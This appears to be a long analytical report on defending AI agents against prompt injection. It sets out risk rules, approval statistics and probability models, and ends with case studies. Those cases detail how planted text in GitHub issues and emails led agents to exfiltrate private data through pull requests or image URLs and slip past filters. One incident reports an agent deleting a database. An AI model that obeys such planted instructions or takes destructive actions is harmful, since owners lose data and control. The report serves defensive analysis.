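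Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes the filter's confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the inbox assistant wouldn't have. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. But keeping a defence's design secret offered limited protection, since attackers beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked. The defences also surrounded older models, so these rates don't carry over to Opus 5. Fixed attacks are still an unreliable test, because some of the defences that did best against them were among the easiest to break.

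Other work supports this. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defences with success rates above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* showed that AI coding assistants can read a defence's code and write attacks against it. These attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, so adapting an attack may no longer require much expertise. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a test with 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker adapts to the agent's earlier responses. The success rate for the attacker's first message alone was between 0% and 1%, so a test that stopped there would reveal very little about a persistent attacker.

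The Trajectory Labs result is less conclusive by this standard. The testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, which makes the test fairer, but the attackers had no chance to learn from their failures. The test also used only 72 different scenarios. Even if these were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of such situations, at 95% confidence.

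The test also shows little about what auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, which would be about two in 2,160 attempts if three models each faced all 720 attacks.

### How carefully people approve actions

Meta's exception for supervised agents protects the owner only if the supervisor notices a dangerous request, and Anthropic has found that people often don't.

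Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they look more closely at larger, less frequent questions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

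Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer to auto mode would still have let 110 through.

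The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the damage. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a request look routine. The inbox assistant's owner might do better than 13.6% if the assistant asked only before writing to a new recipient, but would probably do worse if they had to approve every mailbox search.

### Why Anthropic made automatic approval the default

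In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Other software scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the model if it finds any. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval.

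On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too.

Safety was one reason. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its monitoring had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

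Anthropic also wanted agents to work for longer without interruption. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) argues that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Business users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although those who adopted it may already have been more productive.

The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that auto mode often replaces very little protection. A user who has turned off every check benefits from a classifier, even an imperfect one. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these rates aren't estimates for normal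 use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

These rates are higher than the 0% in the injection test because the other two tests gave the classifier a harmful action directly. In the injection test, an attacker first had to fool the model and then get the harmful action past the classifier. If attackers find a reliable way to fool the model, the classifier's own miss rate becomes much more important.

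Willison gives an example of an attack that might get past both the model and the classifier. A software package comes with instructions for the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, and that program steals the user's data. Running it looks like a normal part of the job, so there is no obvious sign of an attack.

This makes Meta's exception awkward, because it covers other reliable means of validation as well as human approval. If ordinary human approval is enough, auto mode should easily qualify. But a check can outperform inattentive people and still be unreliable, and the experiment could equally be a reason to narrow the exception for human approval.

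### Modes that switch off a leg

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works whether or not a model or a person recognises an attack. Anthropic's Claude chat app restricts outgoing requests in a similar way. Its tool for opening web pages accepts only addresses that the user has typed or the search tool has returned. An attacker can still tell the model to put private data into a web address, but the tool will not open that address.

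Willison describes how Ayush Paul found a gap in the restriction. The tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website with a link for each letter and instructions that led the model to spell out private information by following the links. The site's owner could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links.

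A hard restriction can fail, but it fails differently from a filter. An attacker can keep rephrasing a message until a filter accepts it, but once Anthropic had removed the extra links, no rewording could reopen that route. The fix also means that Claude can no longer use this tool to browse from one page to the next. A developer has to accept that kind of loss to get a guarantee that auto mode can't provide.

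Auto mode has a partial equivalent, because Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. This policy is absolute, but it works only if the classifier recognises the action. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that the security researcher Ariel Fogel found that lists of approved commands made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands that the owner had already approved. Fogel considers the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful but incomplete, and recommends monitoring that can stop an agent as fast as it acts.

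### Official and vendor guidance

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, permits the combination without relying on trust in the model. It tells companies to assume that anything an agent reads may be hostile and to prevent such text from authorising an important action. Its central measure is the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can do before an independent person or system has to decide.

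In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent has to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The model may obey, but the company's rules block the change, and the agent can propose code but can't add it to the finished product. An attack might therefore waste time but do little damage.

OpenAI also acknowledges that approval has limits. If an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a message, a person can stop the message from going out, but the agent has still read the records and might disclose them through another channel. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what an agent can read and what it can send. Approving the inbox assistant's outgoing mail wouldn't be enough if the assistant could also load images from a stranger's website.

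The NCSC's principle of reduced privileges supports this point, because an assistant that can't search private mail after reading a stranger's email has less to leak through an overlooked channel. The principle is stricter than OpenAI's advice on access, but neither organisation treats a low attack success rate as a substitute for limits outside the model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. The list is short enough that a reviewer might still pay attention. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

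### Evidence that would justify an exception

To justify lifting the rule, the owner of the inbox assistant would need a test of the assistant itself, not just the model's system card. The test should use the assistant's actual tools and safeguards and a copy of a realistic mailbox. The attackers should include humans, know how the safeguards work, and change their approach after seeing the result of each attempt. They should get at least as many attempts as a stranger could make before the owner noticed.

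The most useful result would be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If no attempt succeeds in any of n independent scenarios, the upper limit on that share is about 3/n at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 scenarios without a success to support a claim that the share is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. These figures apply only to attackers like the ones in the test. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A new type of attack would therefore be a reason to test again, as would a new model, tool or safeguard.

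The acceptable share of successful attacks depends on how much damage one success could do. Three hundred test scenarios without a successful attack might be enough for an assistant that handles lunch orders, particularly if it can send only a few messages before it stops. They would be weak evidence for the safety of an assistant that can reach password resets, because a single leak could give an attacker the owner's other accounts. The owner could get more protection for less money by keeping password resets out of the assistant's reach and personally approving each message to a new recipient.

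## When a combination carries risk that an average hides

The inbox assistant can leak its owner's password reset emails only if it receives a stranger's instruction, follows it, finds the emails and sends them out. If any step fails, the attack fails, so the chance of a leak is a product of probabilities, whereas most scoring systems add or average.

### Data theft as a chain

Let u be the probability that a planted instruction enters the model's input, m the probability that the model then follows it, r the probability that the agent then gets hold of private data, and x the probability that the data then gets out. The probability of a leak is

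P = u × m × r × x.

The factors u, r and x correspond to the three legs of the trifecta, and m is the model's tendency to obey. If all three legs are fully open, u, r and x equal 1 and P = m, so only the model's resistance protects the owner. If any leg is completely closed, P = 0 whatever the model does.

*MATRA* (2026) uses a similar structure to analyse a real agent, OpenClaw. In each of its data-theft scenarios, the attacker must both manipulate the model and get the data out. It also includes scenarios without an attacker, in which the model's own error replaces manipulation. The trifecta would miss these if the agent read nothing from strangers.

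The word "then" in the definitions means that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the inbox assistant may write only to 50 approved colleagues. For most attackers, x is close to zero. But an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account can send the instruction from that account and receive the data there, so x is close to 1. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give an extreme example of ignoring this kind of dependence. If two steps are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1, both happen with a probability of 0.1, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.01.

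### What averaging does to the chain

The table scores two hypothetical agents on ten factors, from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). The mail agent has good logs, trained users and a reliable supplier, but it scores close to 1 on each capability in the dangerous combination. The offline agent is poorly run but has no way to send anything out.

| | Mail agent | Offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text reaches the model | 0.9 | 1.0 |
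| Agent gets private data | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Data gets out | 0.9 | 0 |
| Seven other factors, each | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average of all ten | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Chance of a leak if the model obeys | 0.73 | 0 |

The average rates the offline agent as much riskier than the mail agent, although only the mail agent can leak data. The offline agent's score reflects bad logging and untrained users, which can cause other trouble, but it is a poor measure of the risk of data theft.

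The two errors have different causes. The product of three numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the cube of their average, so a product of 0.73 requires an average of at least 0.9. An average of the three legs alone would never hide a wide-open chain. The mail agent looks safe because its average also includes seven unrelated factors, which dilute the three that matter. The false alarm can happen without dilution. Legs of 1, 1 and 0 have a higher average (0.67) than legs of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, but their product is 0 rather than 0.22.

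Addition can still work if the assessor adds logarithms, because

log P = log u + log m + log r + log x.

This is the multiplicative form that Einhorn used to approximate conjunctive judgement. As a leg's value approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and no finite value elsewhere can offset it. So the problem is adding the raw ratings instead of their logarithms, and including factors that aren't part of the chain.

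### One bad value or all three

The combination rule allows an agent to have two of the three risky properties as long as the third is absent. In the chain model, this is right if "absent" means a probability of exactly zero. A separate veto on each property would be much stricter, because a single bad value would be enough to stop the agent. It would stop seven of the eight possible profiles, while the combination rule stops one.

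In ELECTRE, the family of decision methods that Figueira and colleagues describe, a single criterion can veto the claim that one option is at least as good as another. The method first adds up the weights of the criteria that support the claim. In the earlier comparison of two inbox assistants, A did at least as well as B on three of four equally weighted criteria, so the support, c, is 0.75. The method then checks whether any criterion strongly opposes the claim. Here, protection against data leaving vetoed it, because A scored 5.4 and B scored 8.5.

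The version called ELECTRE III makes the veto gradual. With Figueira and colleagues' thresholds, opposition, d, rises from 0 at a gap of 2 to 1 at a gap of 3. Once d is greater than c, the credibility of the claim is

c × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − c).

If A had scored 6.0, the gap would be 2.5 and the credibility would stay at 0.75. At 5.6 the credibility would fall to 0.30, and at 5.4 it would be zero, whatever A's other advantages. This gradual decline makes the boundary less abrupt, but someone still has to choose where opposition begins and where it becomes absolute. Figueira and colleagues say that such thresholds have no "true value" to be discovered in the decision maker's mind. They also say that ELECTRE is unsuitable when every option needs a score, which rules it out for ordering a long queue of agents.

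### The weights a sum would need

A scoring system could imitate the combination rule if the legs had enough weight. Give each leg a weight of w, let the other factors add anything from 0 to S, and flag an agent if its total exceeds t. The sum has to satisfy two conditions:

- It flags an agent with all three legs even if the other factors add nothing, so 3w > t.
- It doesn't flag an agent with two legs even if the other factors add their maximum, so 2w + S ≤ t.

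Together these give 2w + S < 3w, or

w > S.

Each leg must outweigh all the other factors combined, and the three legs must make up more than three quarters of the maximum score.

Ten equal weights, as in the AIVSS factor sum, fail this test. If three of the ten factors are the legs, then w = 1 and S = 7. Treating every factor as yes or no gives 1,024 possible profiles, of which 128 have all three legs. To catch all 128, the assessor must flag every total of 3 or more, including 840 profiles that lack at least one leg. Only a cutoff of 10 avoids all false alarms, and it catches just one of the 128.

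A sum with w > S is compensatory in form only. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009), a review of how consumers narrow down products, discusses a way to tell real trade-offs from disguised vetoes. A sum counts as compensatory only if no factor is more than q times as important as any other, with q typically set at 4. At that setting, a leg can weigh at most four times as much as the lightest other factor, so it can outweigh no more than three other factors together. A score with three legs and four or more other factors therefore cannot both imitate the combination rule and stay compensatory in this sense.

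### Rules with no equivalent sum

Some rules can't be turned into a weighted sum at all, however extreme the weights. Meta's Rule of Two is one of them if the assessor lists its five properties separately. It flags an agent that reads untrusted content (U), has private data (P) or a sensitive system (S), and can communicate externally (X) or change state (W). Consider four agents that all read untrusted content:

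| Other properties | Rule of Two |
|---|---|
| Private data, external communication | Flagged |
| Sensitive system, changing state | Flagged |
| Private data, sensitive system | Not flagged |
| External communication, changing state | Not flagged |

Suppose a set of weights reproduced these verdicts. The two flagged agents would each score above t, so together they would score above 2t. The other two would each score at most t, so together they would score at most 2t. But the two pairs have the same properties in total, so their combined scores must be equal, which is a contradiction.

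Hauser and colleagues call this kind of rule a disjunction of conjunctions. Their example is a buyer who will consider either a hybrid that seats five or a sporty sedan that handles well. In a study of handheld GPS devices, these rules were better than simpler screening rules at predicting which products people would consider, but an unrestricted weighted sum was almost as good.

A weighted total can nearly reproduce the Rule of Two. Suppose an assessor gives an agent 4 points for reading untrusted content, 2 each for communicating and changing state, and 1 each for access to private data and access to a sensitive system. Flagging totals of 7 or more then matches the rule on 31 of the 32 possible profiles. The only error is a false alarm for an agent that has the first three capabilities but neither kind of access. Willison had objected to Meta's calling almost exactly that combination safe,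 so the error may not matter much. The assessor can also avoid it by using Meta's grouping, which counts either kind of access as one property and either communicating or changing state as another. Three equal weights are then enough, but the assessor has already applied most of the rule by grouping the capabilities.

### Several routes to one leak

Reliability engineers have studied dangerous combinations since the 1960s, when Bell Labs developed fault trees to analyse a ballistic missile. A fault tree starts from the failure of the whole system and works down to its parts. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. A cut set is a set of events that together cause the failure, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would also cause the failure.

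The trifecta is a minimal cut set for data theft, provided the model obeys the attacker's instructions, and it matches the minimal unsafe sets in Spera's theorem. In a real agent, though, each leg is usually an OR gate, meaning that any one of several routes can supply it. In *MATRA*, for example, OpenClaw can send data out with a tool such as email, or by sending a Telegram message with the data in a web address, which the user's Telegram app loads automatically. If an agent has three ways to receive strangers' text, two stores of private data and two outlets, the trifecta expands into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 minimal cut sets. Closing one outlet removes six of them, but any one of the other six is still enough for a leak.

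An example from Ruijters and Stoelinga shows when a combination is the wrong thing to worry about. Three events with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 must all happen, which gives 0.012. The system also fails if a fourth event happens, with a probability of 0.1. The total is

1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.1108.

Halving the risk from the combination would only reduce this to 0.1054. If the inbox assistant's supplier stores a copy of the whole mailbox and has a one-in-ten chance of a breach, the owner should probably reduce the risk from the supplier before dealing with the trifecta.

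Attack trees apply the same idea to deliberate attacks, with the attacker's goal at the top. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argues that "security" means little without asking "Secure from whom?" or "Secure for how long?" The first question especially matters here because attackers, unlike failing parts, choose their route. Blocking 11 of the 12 routes might considerably reduce accidental leaks, but an attacker who knows about the twelfth will use it.

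Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, questions whether multiplying these factors is a good guide to spending on defences against terrorism. One difficulty is that the factors may be correlated. Suppose attackers target one agent on half of all days, and its defences fail on half of all days. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.25, but if the attackers strike only on the days when its defences fail, the true figure is 0.5. A second agent with independent figures of 0.6 and 0.6 has a risk of 0.36, so multiplying wrongly ranks it as the riskier of the two. Attackers who wait for news of a weakness before sending emails would create this correlation. The chain model avoids the error only if the assessor estimates each step under the conditions the attacker would choose.

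### When blocking pays

A high probability of a leak doesn't by itself justify blocking an agent. Let p be the probability of a successful attack within a year, L the loss it would cause, and B the benefit that the owner would give up by blocking the agent for that year. If the owner wants the best result on average, blocking pays when

p × L > B, or p > B ÷ L.

Suppose the inbox assistant saves its owner $2,000 a year and a leak of password resets would cost $200,000. Blocking it pays if p, the chance of a leak in a year, is above 1%. An assistant that handles lunch orders might save the same amount and risk only $500, so blocking it would lose money even if a leak were certain. The trifecta rule would block both. If the loss would bankrupt the owner, the threshold should be lower than B ÷ L (the benefit divided by the loss), because an average treats a ruinous loss as if the owner could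 recover from it.

The owner can also restrict the assistant. If a restriction costs C and reduces the probability of a leak from p to p′, it pays when

(p − p′) × L > C.

Approving each message to a new recipient might take $200 worth of the owner's time a year. That would be worth the expense if p was above 0.1% and approval prevented every leak, or if p was above 0.2% and it prevented half of them. Both thresholds are well below the 1% threshold for blocking. This is a good argument for requiring some restriction on every agent with the trifecta, but a weaker one for requiring refusal.

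### Repeated attempts

The probability p covers a whole year, during which an attacker may try many times. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If the owner can accept a yearly risk of 1% and expects 100 independent attempts, each attempt must have at most about a 0.01% chance of success. The 0.09% measured for Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards would be about nine times too high. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. The case for an absolute rule is strongest here, because few owners can measure m precisely enough to rely on it. But an owner can reduce the number of attempts. If the assistant stopped after five, the acceptable rate per attempt would rise to 0.2%, and 0.09% would be low enough.

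These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. As the test results for Opus 4.5 suggested, the formula overstates the risk when some situations are much easier to attack than others. It can also mislead in two other ways:

- **The attacker learns.** If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts succeed 43% of the time, compared with 10% under the formula.
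- **Many agents share a weakness.** If 1,000 owners use the same assistant and each has a 1% yearly risk, about ten leaks a year would be normal if the risks were independent. If a single wording worked on every copy, there might be no leaks in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. The average is the same, but a supplier would find the second case much harder to survive.

Ruijters and Stoelinga call the last kind of problem a common cause failure. Their example is a spare part from the same manufacturer as the original, since one defect can disable both. Layers of protection around an agent can also fail together. A filter and an action check that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if the same wording gets past both. Fault trees don't reveal such causes automatically, so experts have to look for them and add them to the tree.

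### Risk matrices and coarse categories

Many organisations rate how often something may happen and how bad it would be, then look up the priority in a table called a risk matrix, instead of estimating probabilities. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that, although this resembles multiplication, the categories can lose most of the information. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

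A risk matrix can give a higher rating to the agent with the lower expected loss. For example, a matrix might rate a risk High if the attack probability and the loss, as a share of the worst possible loss, are both above 0.5, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is. An agent with an attack probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is then Medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. An agent with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is Low, although its expected loss is 0.14. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of the same reversal, which involves fuel leaks and a US military standard, and proposes a quantitative tool based on attack trees instead of a matrix.

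Cox finds that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. They could easily be negatively correlated for agents, because careful owners keep their most valuable data away from the agents that interact with the most strangers.

The criticism also applies to the combination rule, which has only two categories and is therefore even coarser than a matrix.

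### A gate first, then a score

An assessor can combine the two approaches in two stages, first using a gate to identify the agents that can't run as they stand, regardless of score, and then using a score to rank the agents within each group. In the company with 300 agents, the 120 with the trifecta would have to run under restrictions or supervision until someone reviewed them, and reviewers would start with the agents that have the largest expected losses. The score would also show which of the other 180 deserve attention for different reasons.

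Shoppers often screen options this way. Hauser and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of camera buyers had probably used a non-compensatory rule to narrow the field before comparing what was left. Screening saves effort, since a buyer who considers five or six cars does almost as well as one who studies all 350 models. That saving is a reason to use a quick test first, but a company that wrongly approves an agent loses much more than a shopper who wrongly rejects a good car.

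A more relevant example comes from software security, where the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC helped develop, replaces scores with a decision tree. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) argue that decisions are actions, not numbers. They calculate that, because CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, a score of 8.9, labelled High, has a 40% chance of really being Critical. In SSVC, each combination of answers leads directly to an action. For instance, the repair is "scheduled" if a public demonstration of an attack exists, the system has controlled exposure, attacks are laborious and the potential impact is medium.

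The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) has its own version with 36 combinations. The most urgent outcome, "Act", means repairing the flaw as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. "Attend" means repairing it sooner than usual, and "Track" means repairing it on the normal schedule. The table shows the outcomes when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

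| Attacks can be automated | Attacker's control | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Active exploitation works as a gate, because none of the 24 combinations without it leads to "Act", however severe the other answers are. CISA doesn't use points, but a simple score reproduces all the "Act" decisions when exploitation is active. The score adds one point if attacks can be automated, one for total control, and zero, one or two for low, medium or high impact. Three points or more means "Act". This is close to the two-stage design, except that CISA's gate depends on evidence of attacks, while the trifecta depends on what the agent can access.

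The question about automation has its own combination rule: the answer is "yes" only if an attacker can reliably automate all four early steps of an attack, which are finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CISA says "one effective barrier" is enough for a "no", but it also tells analysts to check whether another flaw removes the barrier. For example, a login requirement stops being effective if a second flaw gives the attacker a guest account. Similarly, an assessor who approves an agent because it has no tool for sending data should check whether another tool could send data out.

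A decision tree for agents could be fairly small. It would have 48 combinations if it covered the three legs and a question about supervision, each answered yes or no, and three levels of possible loss. Spring and colleagues suggest that a tree with four outcomes may be too big at about 60 combinations, because analysts then spend time on distinctions that don't affect the decision. One more yes-or-no question would double the total to 96. Different companies could use the same questions and attach different actions to the answers, depending on how much risk they accept.

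Ranking, even after the gate, can miss the best set of measures. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, explains that this may happen when the measures' benefits are correlated. If 40 agents send data through the same gateway, one change there might protect all of them, even if none is near the top of the list. A reviewer who scores agents one by one could miss that change.

### Boundaries and definitions

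With a gate, a small difference in one probability can change the verdict. Suppose an assessor counts a leg as present if its probability is at least 0.1. An agent with values of 0.11 on all three legs fails, although their product is only 0.0013. An agent with values of 1, 1 and 0.09 passes, although its product is 0.09, about 68 times as high. The rule makes this mistake because it treats any probability below 0.1 as if it were zero.

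Most of the problem would be solved if a leg counted as absent only when a hard block was in place. A list of approved recipients with known gaps would then not count as closing the outlet, so the second agent would fail. The first agent would still fail, but an unnecessary restriction usually does less harm than a leaked mailbox. The assessor also needs a policy for missing information. CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. For an agent's legs, it seems safer to assume that they are present until someone shows otherwise.

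The definitions are harder to fix. In a pilot of SSVC, Spring and colleagues had six analysts assess nine flaws from the same written information, once as the software's supplier and once as its user. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | 0.807 |
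| How much control would an attacker gain? | 0.679 |
| How exposed is the system? | 0.480 |
| How would an attack affect the organisation's mission? | 0.146 |
| How would it affect safety? | 0.122 |

The questions about mission and safety had five possible answers, which makes agreement harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But five of the six analysts had helped write the system, and outsiders might well have agreed less. Spring and colleagues later revised several definitions and removed one question, but didn't repeat the test.

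Two assessors should usually agree on whether an agent has a sending tool, because that is a factual question like the one about exploitation. Deciding whether its data is private enough to count, or a system sensitive enough, is closer to the questions on which the analysts disagreed. Assessors may also abandon a definition when it becomes inconvenient. Hauser and colleagues report that people in consumer surveys "happily choose" products with features they had earlier called unacceptable. A company that wants assessors to stick to its gate should therefore write down what counts as each leg, with examples, before anyone asks it to approve a particular agent.

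## What documented attacks show about the rule

Published attacks partly test the trifecta and the Rule of Two. If the rules identify the right danger, successful attacks should use the properties they name, and removing one of those properties should stop the attack. Researchers have described two data thefts from the first half of 2025 in enough detail to check for each property. Both were demonstrations, and no real owner is known to have lost data to either.

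### The attack on GitHub's tool server

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by filing an "issue". Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an attacker could use an issue to steal from someone who has connected an agent to GitHub's MCP server.

The researchers set up a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. On the public one, they filed an issue containing instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, which brought the untrusted content into the model's input. The owner's login also covered the private repositories, so the agent could read them as instructed. The agent then put the private information in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. This served as the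 outbound channel, since anyone could read the pull request. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Claude Desktop, the app in this test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so Meta's rule would have treated the agent as supervised. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

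GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, because its server had worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommended a policy, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent open only one repository per session. A session that reads public issues, which strangers can write, then can't access private repositories, so it lacks one part of the dangerous combination. The owner can no longer have the agent work across several repositories at once.

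### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft about a way to steal that data with a single email, a vulnerability now listed as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

The untrusted content was the email, which could come from any address. Copilot reads an email only if its search system selects it as relevant to the employee's question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email got past it because it addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

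The private data was whatever else was in Copilot's context, including documents and earlier messages. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive item.

Getting the data out was harder, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The researchers had it put the data in the address of an image, which the employee's browser would load automatically. This got past two defences. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question, without clicking on anything.

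Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said no customers had been affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts, and began removing embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming external content. The fix seems mainly to have reduced Copilot's exposure to untrusted content without eliminating it. It is weaker than a limit of one repository per session, because a stranger's text can still reach Copilot alongside private files in other contexts.

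### Thirteen cases compared with the two rules

Willison (2025) classed EchoLeak as another instance of the lethal trifecta. The table below compares EchoLeak and twelve other cases with both rules. Five come from Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, and two from *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on authorisation for agents. *ASTELD* describes the two OpenClaw cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that a coding agent at Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a database.

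The table marks the properties involved in each event, though the agent may have had others. Willison's "untrusted content" and Meta's [A] are similar enough to share a column. [B] covers private data or a sensitive system, and [C] covers external communication or a change of state.

| Case | Untrusted content, [A] | Private data | Outbound channel | [B] | [C] | Rule it fits | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
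| GitHub server, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| Supabase server, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| Cursor with Jira, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
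| ForcedLeak in Salesforce, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Demonstration |
| Planted settings, CVE-2025-59536 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Rule of Two | Reported flaw |
| Clinejection, February 2026 | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Rule of Two, arguably both | Real harm |
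| ClawHavoc in OpenClaw, 2026 | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably both | Real attack |
| OpenClaw session hijack, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Reported flaw |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Real attack |
| Replit database, July 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither | Real harm, no attacker |

Seven cases fit both rules completely, and all seven are demonstrations. The four real events fit less well. The table deliberately includes awkward cases, so its proportions don't show how common each type is.

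### Outlets that are easy to overlook

The seven clear matches are easier to recognize in hindsight than they would have been for an assessor at the time. Somebody reviewing Copilot before January 2025 would have found a filter that removed links, a list of approved domains and no tool for sending messages to strangers. They would naturally have concluded that Copilot lacked the ability to send data out.

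Several other products had similar gaps. Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired, so researchers registered it and collected leaked customer data through it. The approved list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests. Notion's agent leaked a client list through its web search tool, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms.

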